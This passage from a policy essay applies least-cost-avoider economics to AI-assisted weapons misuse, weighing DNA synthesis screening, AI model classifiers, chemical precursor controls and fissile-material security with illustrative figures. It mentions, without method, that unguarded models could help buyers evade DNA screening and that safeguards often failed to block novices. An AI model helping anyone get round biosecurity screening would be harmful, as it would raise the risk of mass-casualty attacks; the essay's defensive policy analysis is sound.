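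Many industrial chemicals have far more suppliers than methamphetamine precursors had in 1995, so closing one or two companies would achieve less. Drug makers buy precursors repeatedly and lose sales during a shortage, so they have a strong reason to find a new source, while someone planning a single attack may need to buy only once. A tripled price would hardly deter him, and a four-month shortage might only postpone the attack. But he probably lacks the drug trade's contacts, and he risks exposure each time he approaches a stranger.

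Success also has to be measured differently for weapons. Halving the supply of a drug does a lot of good even though plenty remains available. With a weapon that could kill thousands, a single purchase can lead to most of the harm. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that a seller notices the one dangerous customer, which the methamphetamine study did not estimate.

Even a temporary effect has value. Suppose the chance of an attack causing $10 billion in harm is 1% a year. Enforcement halves that chance at first, but the effect fades steadily to nothing over 18 months. Enforcement would then remove a total of 0.375 percentage points of risk, worth $37.5 million. A control that kept working would be worth $50 million every year, but it would also have continuing costs.

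Drug controls need constant revision to stay effective, because traffickers switch to unlisted substitutes, and each addition to a list creates new work for distributors. In September 2026, the EU brought nine more drug precursors under control after assessments by its drugs agency, EUDA. In November, two committees of the European Parliament backed a broader reform by 85 votes to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), the reform would require suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals to register above certain quantities, and online marketplaces to check sellers' authorisations before listing their goods.

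Later studies suggest that precursor rules work better against amateurs than against organised groups. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied American laws that required a prescription for a methamphetamine precursor. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but are unlikely to change drug use much, because production may move to other states. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved in the Czech market, where small producers had been typical, and that overall arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly improve.

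This result is disappointing for drug policy because organised groups can replace the amateurs' output. It is more encouraging for preventing weapons misuse. A lone novice with an AI model may gain knowledge but not a criminal network, and if a distributor turns him away, no one else will necessarily carry out the attack.

### Fissile material

By contrast, only about two dozen countries hold a kilogram or more of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons. Producing more takes large industrial plants, which so far only states have built and run.

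Controls on fissile material cost the public very little. Almost no private business needs the material, so strict rules turn away hardly any lawful customers. Guarding and accounting for the stocks is expensive, but governments would pay for most of that anyway, to prevent accidents and keep the material from other states. Only part of the expense therefore counts as a cost of preventing AI-assisted misuse.

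Invented figures can show why the test favours controlling the material. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of building a working weapon that would cause $1 trillion in harm. Suppose also that an AI model without safeguards would double the group's chance of building the weapon.

| Yearly chance of obtaining material | Expected harm without AI help | Expected harm with AI help | Value of a safeguard that removes four-fifths of the added harm |
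|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $200 million | $80 million |

If security at storage sites fell from the level in the first row to the level in the second, expected harm would rise tenfold, whereas the AI model only doubles it. Good security also reduces the value of a developer's safeguard, from $80 million to $8 million a year in this example.

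A safeguard worth $8 million may still cost much less than that. A developer that already runs a classifier for biological and chemical weapons can extend it to nuclear ones with little extra computing, although it would also refuse some questions from engineers and students. The safeguard would matter most if guards had failed to stop a group from stealing material and the group lacked the skill to use it. A developer might also notice someone planning a theft and alert the authorities before it happened.

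Thousands of hospitals and industrial companies use radioactive sources that could go into "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. The case for relying on a few guarded sites therefore does not extend to these sources, and controlling them is closer to the problem chemical distributors face.

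## Comparing the parties when every safeguard is incomplete

In the first railway example, only one party needed to act, because either could prevent every fire. Every precaution against weapons misuse is incomplete, so if the cheapest one leaves a lot of harm unprevented, a more expensive one may be worth adding.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether to add a second precaution depends on how it and the first affect each other. They are substitutes if either makes the other less useful, and complements if either makes the other more useful. Economists who study accidents also call these alternative care and joint care. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) explains that the search for a single cheapest avoider suits only perfect substitutes, where one party's care leaves nothing for the other to do. For example, if a diver is about to hit a swimmer, either can prevent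 the collision by changing course.

Most precautions that can substitute for each other do so only partly. Good brakes make a seat belt less useful because they prevent some crashes, but nearly every driver should have both. A second precaution is worth adding if the harm it would prevent with the first already in place outweighs its cost.

Shavell extends his formula to cover this case. If one party spends x on precaution and the other spends y, society's aim is to minimise

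x + y + p(x, y)h

where p(x, y) is the probability of an accident given what both of them spend, and h is the harm. The best answer can have both parties spending something. It is also harder to find than in the one-party case, because a court or regulator has to know how well the precautions work together as well as how well each works alone.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose expected harm is 1,000 a year. Screening by DNA synthesis firms costs 20 and halves the harm. A safeguard on AI models costs 60 and cuts the harm by 30%. With both in place, the safeguard removes 30% of the 500 that screening leaves, so 350 remains. The table adds the cost of the precautions to the remaining harm. Its last column covers a complication explained below.

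| Precautions | Their cost | Total if harm is 1,000 | Total if harm is 300 | Total if harm is 300 and an unguarded model weakens screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Screening only | 20 | 520 | 170 | 245 |
| Model safeguard only | 60 | 760 | 270 | 270 |
| Both | 80 | 430 | 185 | 185 |

If the original harm is 1,000, both parties should act. If it is 300, screening alone is best, because the safeguard would cost 60 and remove only 45 of the 150 in harm that screening leaves. With screening in place, the safeguard removes 15% of the original harm, so it is worth its cost only if that harm is above 400. Screening therefore doubles the amount of harm needed to justify the safeguard, from 200 to 400.

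In this example, the materials-first position is right if expected harm is below 400 and wrong if it is above. Estimates of real expected harm are too vague to settle which side of such a threshold it falls on. A range of 100 to 4,000, for instance, is consistent with both answers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

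The assumed 30% cut also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The models would then account for half of the risk, which is the most that perfect safeguards on every model could remove. Cutting the total risk by 30% would require preventing three-fifths of what the models add.

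That may overstate how well the safeguards tested so far work. Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, reports that nearly 90% of participants in a study of novices doing digital biology tasks met no meaningful barrier from the models' safeguards. Developers may have chosen to allow some of the information the participants asked for, and a classifier aimed at the most dangerous requests could do better. But if the safeguard in the example cut harm by only 10%, it would be worth adding to screening only if expected harm were above 1,200.

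The example also assumes that the safeguard works equally well against attackers screening catches and those it misses. If the safeguard stopped only people screening would have caught, it would add nothing. At an expected harm of 1,000, the total with both precautions would then be 580 rather than 430. If it stopped only people screening missed, the two would remove 80% of the harm and the total would be 280. Some overlap is likely, since a novice who depends on a chatbot is also likely to fail a check on his laboratory and employer. An insider with his own materials and expertise may get past both.

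### When an unguarded model weakens screening

Suppose that a model without safeguards can help buyers defeat screening, so that screening alone cuts the harm by 25% instead of 50%. As the last column of the table shows, the total cost is then 245 with screening alone and still 185 with both precautions, so both parties should act even though expected harm is only 300.

The two precautions are now complements. The safeguard reduces harm by 90 on its own, but by 120 when added to screening, because it also restores screening to full strength. The level of harm above which the safeguard is worth its cost falls from 400 to 150.

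Some screening tools missed AI-designed sequences before they were updated, which is some evidence for this interaction. Chan and colleagues also discuss this case. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe a joint effort across several sectors to prepare screening for AI design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already urged AI developers, biosecurity experts and synthesis companies to work together on this. Nobody has measured how much AI weakens screening in ordinary business, so the fall from 50% to 25% could be far too large or too small.

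The evidence concerns specialised design tools more than chatbots, which changes who would have to act. Chan and colleagues explain that these tools work on biological sequences and cannot detect a user's intent, so developers cannot train them to refuse suspicious requests as chatbots do. Developers have to filter the training data, check the output or restrict access instead. In a survey Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A rule covering only the largest AI companies would not apply to many of these tools, although it could cover chatbots that operate them for users.

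Better screening software might also solve the problem more cheaply. At an expected harm of 300, an update that restored screening to full strength would be better value than the model safeguard if it cost less than 15 a year. But screening companies can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and the model safeguard gives some protection while they look for the rest.

The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) treats evasion with AI as less urgent than getting more firms to screen, on the grounds that attackers have little need for AI to evade screening when many firms don't screen at all. If so, the interaction between model safeguards and screening is fairly weak today and will grow as screening spreads. A successful screening law would then leave less harm for model safeguards to prevent, but it would also make them more useful for protecting screening from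 evasion.

A government can act before settling the question. In the example with an expected harm of 300, adding an unnecessary safeguard wastes 15, whereas omitting a necessary one costs 60. Both parties should therefore act if there is more than a one-in-five chance that unguarded models weaken screening that much.

### What the formula leaves out

Shavell's formula covers precautions and harm. A regulator also has to consider how many parties it must supervise, what each of them knows, how quickly they can adapt and how much of the harm falls abroad.

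The number of parties affects what Calabresi called tertiary costs, the expense of running the system. The Institute for Progress counts about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, a much narrower group than the 1,000 synthesis companies on the IBBIS map. If supervising each party cost $50,000 a year, the annual total would be $10 million for those 200 companies, about $55 million for the 1,107 biological AI tools, and $2.25 billion for the 45,000 American sites that handle hazardous chemicals.

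A regulator cannot save money by supervising only a few synthesis firms, because each firm's screening is more effective when other firms screen too. The Institute for Progress worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker who may try several suppliers. In the model, raising the share of firms that screen from 10% to 20% barely reduced risk, but risk fell quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%.

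Screening can help even if only some firms do it, because attackers who cannot tell which firms screen may be afraid to order. The Institute for Progress compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison overstates the benefit of screening, because a car thief faces the risk with every theft, while an attacker may place only a few orders. The think tank's own model also predicts little benefit from low coverage. Still, the LoJack comparison supports the advice not to publish lists of firms that screen. The new American policy's public list of certified suppliers makes compliance easier but removes some of the uncertainty that deters attackers.

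Each party also has different information. A DNA order reveals more about its purpose than an order for almost any other laboratory product, but a synthesis firm cannot see what its customer asked a chatbot. The developer of a closed model usually cannot see whether a user goes on to buy anything. Pooling records would give companies more complete information, but it would expose many innocent researchers to suspicion.

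The speed of adaptation depends on the law as well as the technology. The developer of a closed model can change its classifier without asking anyone. Synthesis firms can update their software too, but official rules on screening have changed slowly. Hopkins notes that the US government issued screening guidance only twice, more than ten years apart, and warns that rules based on fixed lists of sequences may soon become obsolete. Standards based on what a screening tool can detect would last longer, since companies could change their methods without waiting for a new rule.

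AI is also making screening cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* identifies cost as a major barrier to wider use, and the Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer more than tenfold with no loss of accuracy. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, observes that accident law has changed before when new technology changed who the least-cost avoider was. A ranking made today could be out of date within a few years, so a law that names one responsible industry should have a review date.

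Governments can easily undercount harm abroad. Suppose expected harm is 1,000 worldwide, but only 300 of it falls in the country writing the rules. That country's government would require both screening and the model safeguard if it counted all the harm, but only screening if it counted just its own residents. Since a pandemic would not stay in one country, national governments acting alone will tend to require too few safeguards.

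No single government can reach all the suppliers either. The Institute for Progress estimates that 25% of the companies making gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. American and European laws would directly cover only 36%, which is below the range where the think tank's model shows large gains. Voluntary screening elsewhere adds to that coverage. Buying power does too, and Hopkins estimates that American rules could use it to reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. China still has no national screening rules, but its largest suppliers have joined the main trade body and say they screen.

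| Party | How many to supervise | What they know | How fast they can adapt | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A few leading chatbot companies, but more than 1,000 biological tools | What the model can do, and what users ask if it is closed | Fast for closed models; not at all for copies already released | Closed models can carry their safeguards everywhere; open ones spread without control |
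| DNA synthesis firms | About 200 for gene-length DNA | The customer and the sequence | Fast for software, slow for official standards | Large markets can influence foreign sellers |
| Chemical distributors | Very many, often handling ordinary products | The customer and the quantity, but seldom the real purpose | Slow where the law has to add each chemical to a list | Mostly national, with treaty controls on some trade |
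| Lawful end users | Thousands of laboratories and many millions of chatbot users | Their own staff, stocks and projects | Fast in one laboratory, slow across a country | Mostly local, though grant conditions can reach foreign partners |

### How the ranking changes with the weapon

For biological weapons, DNA synthesis firms come first. There are few of them, they have unusually good information, and screening is cheap compared with the harm. The Institute for Progress and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone might interrupt an attack, including the supply of ordinary laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. The think tank campaigns for mandatory screening, so an independent check would be useful. Developers of closed models come second, mainly because classifiers have become so cheap to run. Laboratories that store dangerous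 organisms should come before both when the threat is theft by an insider, because the insider may not need to order DNA or use a chatbot.

The order is less clear for chemical weapons. Suppliers come first for the few chemicals with almost no lawful market, because they can refuse most private buyers at little cost. For a chemical that thousands of businesses buy every week, distributors lose much of that advantage. A developer can cover questions about many chemicals with one classifier, so developers might be cheaper to regulate. But the uplift trials described earlier concern biology, so the benefit of a chemical safeguard is harder to judge.

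For nuclear weapons, the governments and licensed operators that guard uranium and plutonium rank far above every other party as the cheapest cost avoiders. Chan and colleagues note that fissile material is much easier to account for than digital files or biological material. For dirty bombs, the hospitals and companies that hold radioactive sources rank first, although they are end users and would rank low for most other threats.

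### Layered defence and the need for priorities

Many specialists recommend layered defence, which places safeguards at different stages so that one can catch what another misses. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts it consulted agreed on combining safeguards on AI models with DNA synthesis screening. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, consider screening essential but no longer enough by itself. AI companies broadly accept the layered approach, at least in what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sets out measures for the rest of society alongside safeguards for the models.

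The most relevant numbers come from a survey of opinion, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also made screening mandatory and AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks.

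The experts expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. That would leave 32% of the total risk, close to the 35% of harm that remains with both precautions in the worked example. But a combined figure is not enough to decide how to divide the work, because different pairs of reductions leave about 32%. Screening might cut the risk by 50% and the model measures might cut the remainder by 36%, or screening might cut it by 9% and the model measures might cut the remainder by 65%. Requiring every leading model to stay closed would cost far more than running a classifier, because people would lose the benefits of open-weight models.

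One objection to layered defence is that telling everyone to act avoids deciding who should act first. The objection applies to Chan and colleagues, whose table gives duties to eight groups, from AI developers and cloud companies to research funders and public-health agencies. They identify control over access to models as the most consequential safeguard on the AI side, but they do not rank the eight groups by cost or estimate what each duty would achieve, so a minister who could fund only two of the duties would not know which to choose.

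Adding layers can even make security worse. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examined proposals for more guards at American nuclear sites and identified three ways they could backfire. One fault may disable every layer at once, people may become careless because they expect somebody else to catch a problem, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these ideas, including the shared fault. The simulation was simple and modelled a generic system, but a shared fault could easily arise among AI developers and synthesis firms too. If they relied on the same incomplete list of dangers, both could miss the same attack.

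Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reach a similar conclusion about carelessness from the economics of liability. Suppose an AI developer and a synthesis firm could each prevent a loss of 100 by spending 60, and each thinks a court is equally likely to blame either of them. Each expects to pay 50 if it does nothing, so neither spends the 60, although society would gain 40 if one of them did. A fine for failing to take the precaution, whether or not anyone is hurt, avoids this problem because neither company can leave the precaution to the other. They admit that this assumes an ideal regulator that the industry has not captured.

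These are good reasons to name particular duties, but they do not show that only one party should have one. The worked example suggests how to prioritise precautions and when to stop adding them. At an expected harm of 1,000, screening costs 20 and removes 500, or 25 of harm for every 1 spent. The model safeguard then costs 60 and removes another 150, or 2.5 for every 1 spent. Both are worthwhile, but screening should come first because it removes ten times as much harm for the same money. A further precaution that cost 50 and removed a tenth of the remaining 350 would not be worth adding, because it would prevent only 35 of harm.

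The method can give the wrong answer when precautions are strong complements, like the safeguards on three equally capable AI models in the earlier example. A regulator that considered those developers one at a time would have rejected every safeguard. It makes more sense to evaluate a rule for a whole industry first, and then what a rule for another industry would add.

For biological weapons, this suggests making DNA screening mandatory first, while closed developers keep running cheap classifiers. Expensive measures, such as long delays to new models, need stronger evidence that expected harm is high or that unguarded models weaken screening. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that American law also has gaps on AI, with no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release. It considers outbreak detection too slow as well, so the next precaution worth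 funding may fall to a public-health agency rather than to any of the four parties.

AI companies and synthesis firms have separate budgets, so spending on classifiers need not delay screening. Legislation on one may still have to wait for the other, because lawmakers' time is scarcer. Hopkins notes that Congress has been passing unusually few bills and that disputes between parties and committees can stop even bills with bipartisan support. A screening bill that also covered AI regulation could lose its current broad support, and a delay would be damaging because screening prevents the most harm per dollar.

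## Testing the charge that materials rules shift an AI risk onto other industries

DNA synthesis firms ranked first for biological weapons because they can prevent the most harm per dollar. The ranking does not account for who made an attack more likely. If AI models are raising the risk, the owner of a DNA synthesis company may reasonably ask why she should pay to contain a danger that another industry is increasing.

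### The best case for controlling materials

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the safety of a request to an AI model usually depends on context the model doesn't have. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures people to a harmful web page. The email itself is ordinary, and the fraudster never has to give the model the page it links to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

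They make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model could be certain never to help only if it refused all bioengineering requests. They also think the relevant information is already online and the physical steps are the hard part. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers put a model's output to use. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of harmful sites. For biological weapons, supporters of the materials-first position can point to the synthesis firm, whose staff see the order itself.

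Part of this is now out of date. In the 2026 study of digital biology tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse about one harmless query in 2,000, so they are far from refusing all bioengineering. They cannot guarantee that a model will never help with misuse, but the cheapest-cost-avoider test requires only that a safeguard prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

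The point about context has held up better, but it supports controls on synthetic DNA and fissile material much more strongly than controls on chemicals with large lawful markets. A common industrial chemical is as ordinary as an email, and a distributor often cannot tell what the buyer will do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stop short of the materials-first position. They see some value in training models to refuse. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and cite the least-cost-avoider principle in support. Someone who reviews hundreds of questions from one account has much more context than a model judging a single question. They want most defences outside the model but would still give developers some duties.

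### What the open letter asked for

The organisers published the open letter on screening late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories came from groups that often disagree. Besides the AI executives already mentioned, they included Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM. Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI, also signed.

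In the text FAI published, the signatories asked Congress to make DNA suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop machines check orders and verify customers. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that passed the initial check, even if no single order looked suspicious. They expected that knowing orders are traceable would deter some attackers. They urged Congress to act in the current session and suggested that states consider their own rules.

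The letter's signatories based little of their case on AI. They described the evidence on AI's present effect as "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of the technology. This helps explain why Kapoor and the head of OpenAI could both sign the letter.

The letter contains no duty for AI developers to test their models, monitor users or limit access. It also does not specify who should pay for screening or what should happen to a supplier that breaks the rules. The AI executives could therefore sign without committing their companies to spend anything. But they did not ask Congress to leave AI models unregulated, so the letter does not state the materials-first position. Some signatories would probably not have signed a version with rules for AI.

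OpenAI was also asking for rules on AI that week. Gizmodo reported that the company had published a plan for federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the one in a recent executive order. Gizmodo thought the company was trying to look responsible, and it is easier to propose a rule than to follow it. Still, a company that wanted DNA suppliers to carry the whole burden would have little reason to propose stricter vetting of its own products.

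### Who makes the charge

The charge is that AI companies create a danger, profit from the technology behind it, and then campaign for rules that make other industries pay to contain it. No prominent writer appears to have made this charge in full. Quiroz-Gutierrez made the first part when he wrote that the executives' own technology had helped create the threat, but he did not object to suppliers bearing the cost.

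Geoff Ralston and David Relman, the two signatories who told Wired that AI companies must act as well, made a weaker point, arguing for layered defence. Someone can hold that view and still think synthesis firms should screen at their own expense. Wormuth, the head of NTI and another signatory, similarly writes that screening is "not the only guardrail we should rely on". CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* likewise identifies safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points.

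Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making the full charge, and their reasoning also provides the best case for materials rules. They concede that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers should morally bear some of the cost of AI's harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, but add that the law has no tool to enforce this.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), argues that firms which invest in biosecurity safeguards bear costs that their competitors avoid, which creates a race to the bottom. Making federal money conditional on safeguards would turn this externality into a cost that firms have to manage. A critic could apply the same reasoning to the choice of which industry to regulate, since the AI developer earns the revenue from a more capable model while outsiders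 bear the added risk. If Congress responds by regulating DNA orders, the synthesis firm pays to reduce a risk whose cost the developer never had to bear.

That argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: AI firms create the risk, suppliers bear new costs because of it, and the result is inefficient or unfair.

### Whether AI firms create the risk

People worried about synthetic DNA long before chatbots existed. Epstein and colleagues describe a proposal that the Harvard biologist George Church circulated in 2004 to screen every order, which included a way to cover the cost. That December, Congress made it a crime to synthesise one particularly dangerous virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition was broad enough that DNA companies feared they might unwittingly help a customer commit a serious crime.

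In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common, mandatory screening standards. It also proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that complied, which is essentially the policy the White House issued twenty years later. A 2007 study of policy options covered DNA suppliers, owners of benchtop machines and end users, so it already included the main parties in the biological case apart from AI developers.

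AI companies therefore did not create the original risk, but they may be adding to it. Stewart writes that nobody tightly controlled the materials for making pathogens synthetically, so expertise was the main barrier, and AI now threatens to remove it. On this account, the two industries produce the risk together, because easy access to materials is more dangerous when more people know how to use them. Making the materials harder to get would reduce the danger from that wider knowledge.

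It is meaningful to say that AI adds harm even if, as Coase observed, harm is reciprocal. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, agrees that no harm can occur without a victim, but calls it "misleading" to conclude that the idea of harm is ambiguous. One can still compare expected harm with and without an activity. In the worked example, if expected harm was 300 before AI and is 1,000 with it, AI accounts for 700 of the 1,000. Forecasts from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute imply a similar proportion, about three-quarters, if AI comes to help novices greatly. So AI companies could be responsible for most of the risk even though they did not create the part that existed before them.

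### Whether suppliers bear new costs because of it

AI did not create theCost pressure on synthesis firms, which were already struggling to pay for screening in the 2000s. Epstein and colleagues report that human review proved expensive, especially because the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check. Critics considered it less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months.

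Concern about AI helped turn voluntary screening into a requirement. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. The first rule that tied screening to federal funding came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Mehta and Hopkins also credit the coronavirus pandemic and wider worries about national security, so AI is only one cause of the increase. But without the concern about AI, suppliers would probably have faced some of their current compliance costs later, or not at all.

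Suppliers' own requests for regulation weaken the complaint, made on their behalf, that materials rules shift an AI risk onto them. Seven synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible and well-defined regulation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that many major suppliers supported stronger oversight, and that many leading AI companies had already spent considerable sums on safeguards for their own models. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, quoted by Quartz, said that anyone with the technology to synthesise DNA should know what they are making and for whom. He based that duty on his own industry's technology and did not blame AI.

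His view may not represent every supplier. Most of the companies that signed the letter already screen, and a law would remove their rivals' cost advantage. Firms that have never screened would face a new expense, as would researchers if DNA prices rose. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. It attributes much of this to governments that have not yet taken up the issue, especially in poorer countries, and less to active opposition, though a lack of opposition does not show a willingness to pay.

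Whether AI causes a supplier's costs also depends on whether the precaution was worthwhile without AI. In the worked example, screening costs 20 and halves the harm, so it is worthwhile whenever expected harm is above 40. Expected harm was 300 before AI, so synthesis firms should already have been screening. AI adds to their costs only if it makes screening more expensive. If they had to spend another 10 on software that recognises AI-designed sequences, AI would have caused only that 10.

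The charge would be more accurate for a supplier whose product posed little risk before AI. For example, an ordinary chemical might have an expected harm of 30, and a customer check might cost 20 and halve that harm. The check would save only 15, so it would not be worth requiring. If AI raised the expected harm to 100, the check would save 50 and become worthwhile. A model safeguard that cost 60 and removed 30% of the harm would not be worthwhile for this chemical alone. The supplier would then pay 20 solely because of AI, possible victims would bear 20 more in expected harm than before, and the developer would pay nothing.

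### Whether the arrangement is inefficient

Coase argued that causing a harm does not settle who should prevent it. A railway whose sparks start fires is not necessarily the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. A materials rule can shift a burden from AI developers to suppliers and still leave society better off, as it does in the worked example when expected harm is 300.

| Rule | Developers pay | Synthesis firms pay | Harm left | Total cost |
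|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguard only | 60 | 0 | 210 | 270 |
| Screening only | 0 | 20 | 150 | 170 |

The model safeguard is worth its cost only if nobody screens, so a law requiring screening saves the developers 60 and costs the synthesis firms 20. The critic is right that the law shifts the burden onto another industry, but the shift saves society 100, and possible victims also face less harm.

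AI companies therefore also have a financial interest in the law they asked for. In the example, whenever expected harm is between 200 and 400, a company could fairly cite screening as its reason for opposing rules for AI. That motive is worth knowing about, but it does not make screening a worse policy.

The shift becomes inefficient when expected harm is high and screening replaces the developers' duties. At an expected harm of 1,000, screening alone leaves a total cost of 520, compared with 430 if developers act too. Dropping the model safeguard would save developers 60 and cost everyone else 150. Congress could make this mistake by passing a screening law and treating the AI problem as solved. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that state laws impose the only mandatory AI safety duties in the United States, and that Congress could remove those duties by overriding the states without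 setting a federal standard. They recommend binding duties for both AI developers and synthesis firms.

Price changes can also cause a smaller loss. If synthesis firms had to spend that extra 10 because of AI, they would probably pass it on to their customers. DNA would then cost a little more because of a risk that AI had added, while the price of AI would not reflect it, and researchers would buy slightly too little DNA. Synthetic DNA is usually below 1% of a research budget, so this effect is likely to be minor and does not justify abandoning screening.

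### The risk that nobody pays for

The formula for the best level of precaution, x + p(x)h, takes the amount of risky activity as given. Shavell showed that this leaves out an important choice, which is how much of the activity to do. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing even if he causes an accident. He will therefore drive on a whim, although each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability he would have to pay for the accidents that care cannot prevent, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than its expected harm.

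The same problem affects businesses through their prices. If taxi drivers take proper care and compete with each other, fares fall to the cost of running a taxi and include nothing for injured pedestrians. Passengers then take too many rides. In Shavell's model, society should maximise

b(y) − y[c(x) + l(x)]

where y is the amount sold and b(y) is its value to customers. For each unit sold, c(x) is the cost of production with care x, and l(x) is the expected harm. The right price is c(x) + l(x). Under negligence, a careful seller charges only c(x), so customers buy too much.

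This gives the critic of AI companies a much better argument. The table compares the cheapest set of precautions before AI, when expected harm is 300, with the cheapest set after AI, when expected harm is 1,000.

| Who bears the cost | Before AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis firms, for screening | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| AI developers, for model safeguards | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Possible victims, as remaining harm | 150 | 350 | 200 |
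| Total | 170 | 430 | 260 |

In the last column, everyone has done what the test requires, but AI still costs society an extra 260. Developers pay 60 of that and possible victims bear the other 200. The synthesis firms pay nothing extra in this example. The critics are right that AI developers leave others to bear part of the cost, but most of it falls on the public, not on the other industries.

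The 200 that the developers don't pay affects efficiency only if it changes their decision to release the models. Suppose the models are worth 150 to the developers and their customers, after all ordinary expenses. The developers pay 60 for safeguards and release the models, which leaves them and their customers with a gain of 90. Society loses 110, because the release costs it 260. If the models were worth 500, releasing them would be right, and making the developers pay the other 200 would change only who bore the cost. Not charging them the 200 therefore leads to a bad decision only when the models are worth between 60 and 260.

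A vaccine that scientists develop with AI can help people who never pay the AI developer anything. If the models in the first case were also worth 150 to outsiders, their total value would be 300 and society would gain 40 from their release. Charging the developers for the full 260 of harm would prevent that release. Anyone who wants AI companies to pay for all the harm they impose on outsiders should therefore also consider the benefits outsiders receive for free.

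The activities that matter for weapons misuse are releasing a more capable model, publishing its parameters, and opening sensitive biology functions to more people. Shavell assumed that harm grows in proportion to activity, as it roughly does with miles driven, but more ordinary AI use, such as another million homework questions, would add almost nothing to the risk of weapons misuse. Higher prices for every chatbot conversation would discourage a lot of harmless use and very few attacks.

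Courts usually leave the activity level out of the standard of care because they have difficulty judging it. A judge can more easily decide whether a driver was speeding than how many miles he should have driven that year. Deciding how many models a company should release would be at least as hard. Shavell notes that firms also underinvest in anything else the standard omits, such as safety research. An AI developer that already meets its legal duty gains from research that makes its classifier cheaper, but has less reason to fund research that would help the classifier block more attacks.

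One response is to demand more care than the basic formula would. In Shavell's model, when only the injurer can affect the harm, the best negligence standard is above the level of care that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. The extra care reduces the harm from activity that the court cannot control and makes that activity less attractive. For example, a further AI model safeguard that cost 35 and reduced harm by 30 would fail the ordinary test, but it could still be worth requiring if the expense discouraged enough releases whose risks outweighed their benefits.

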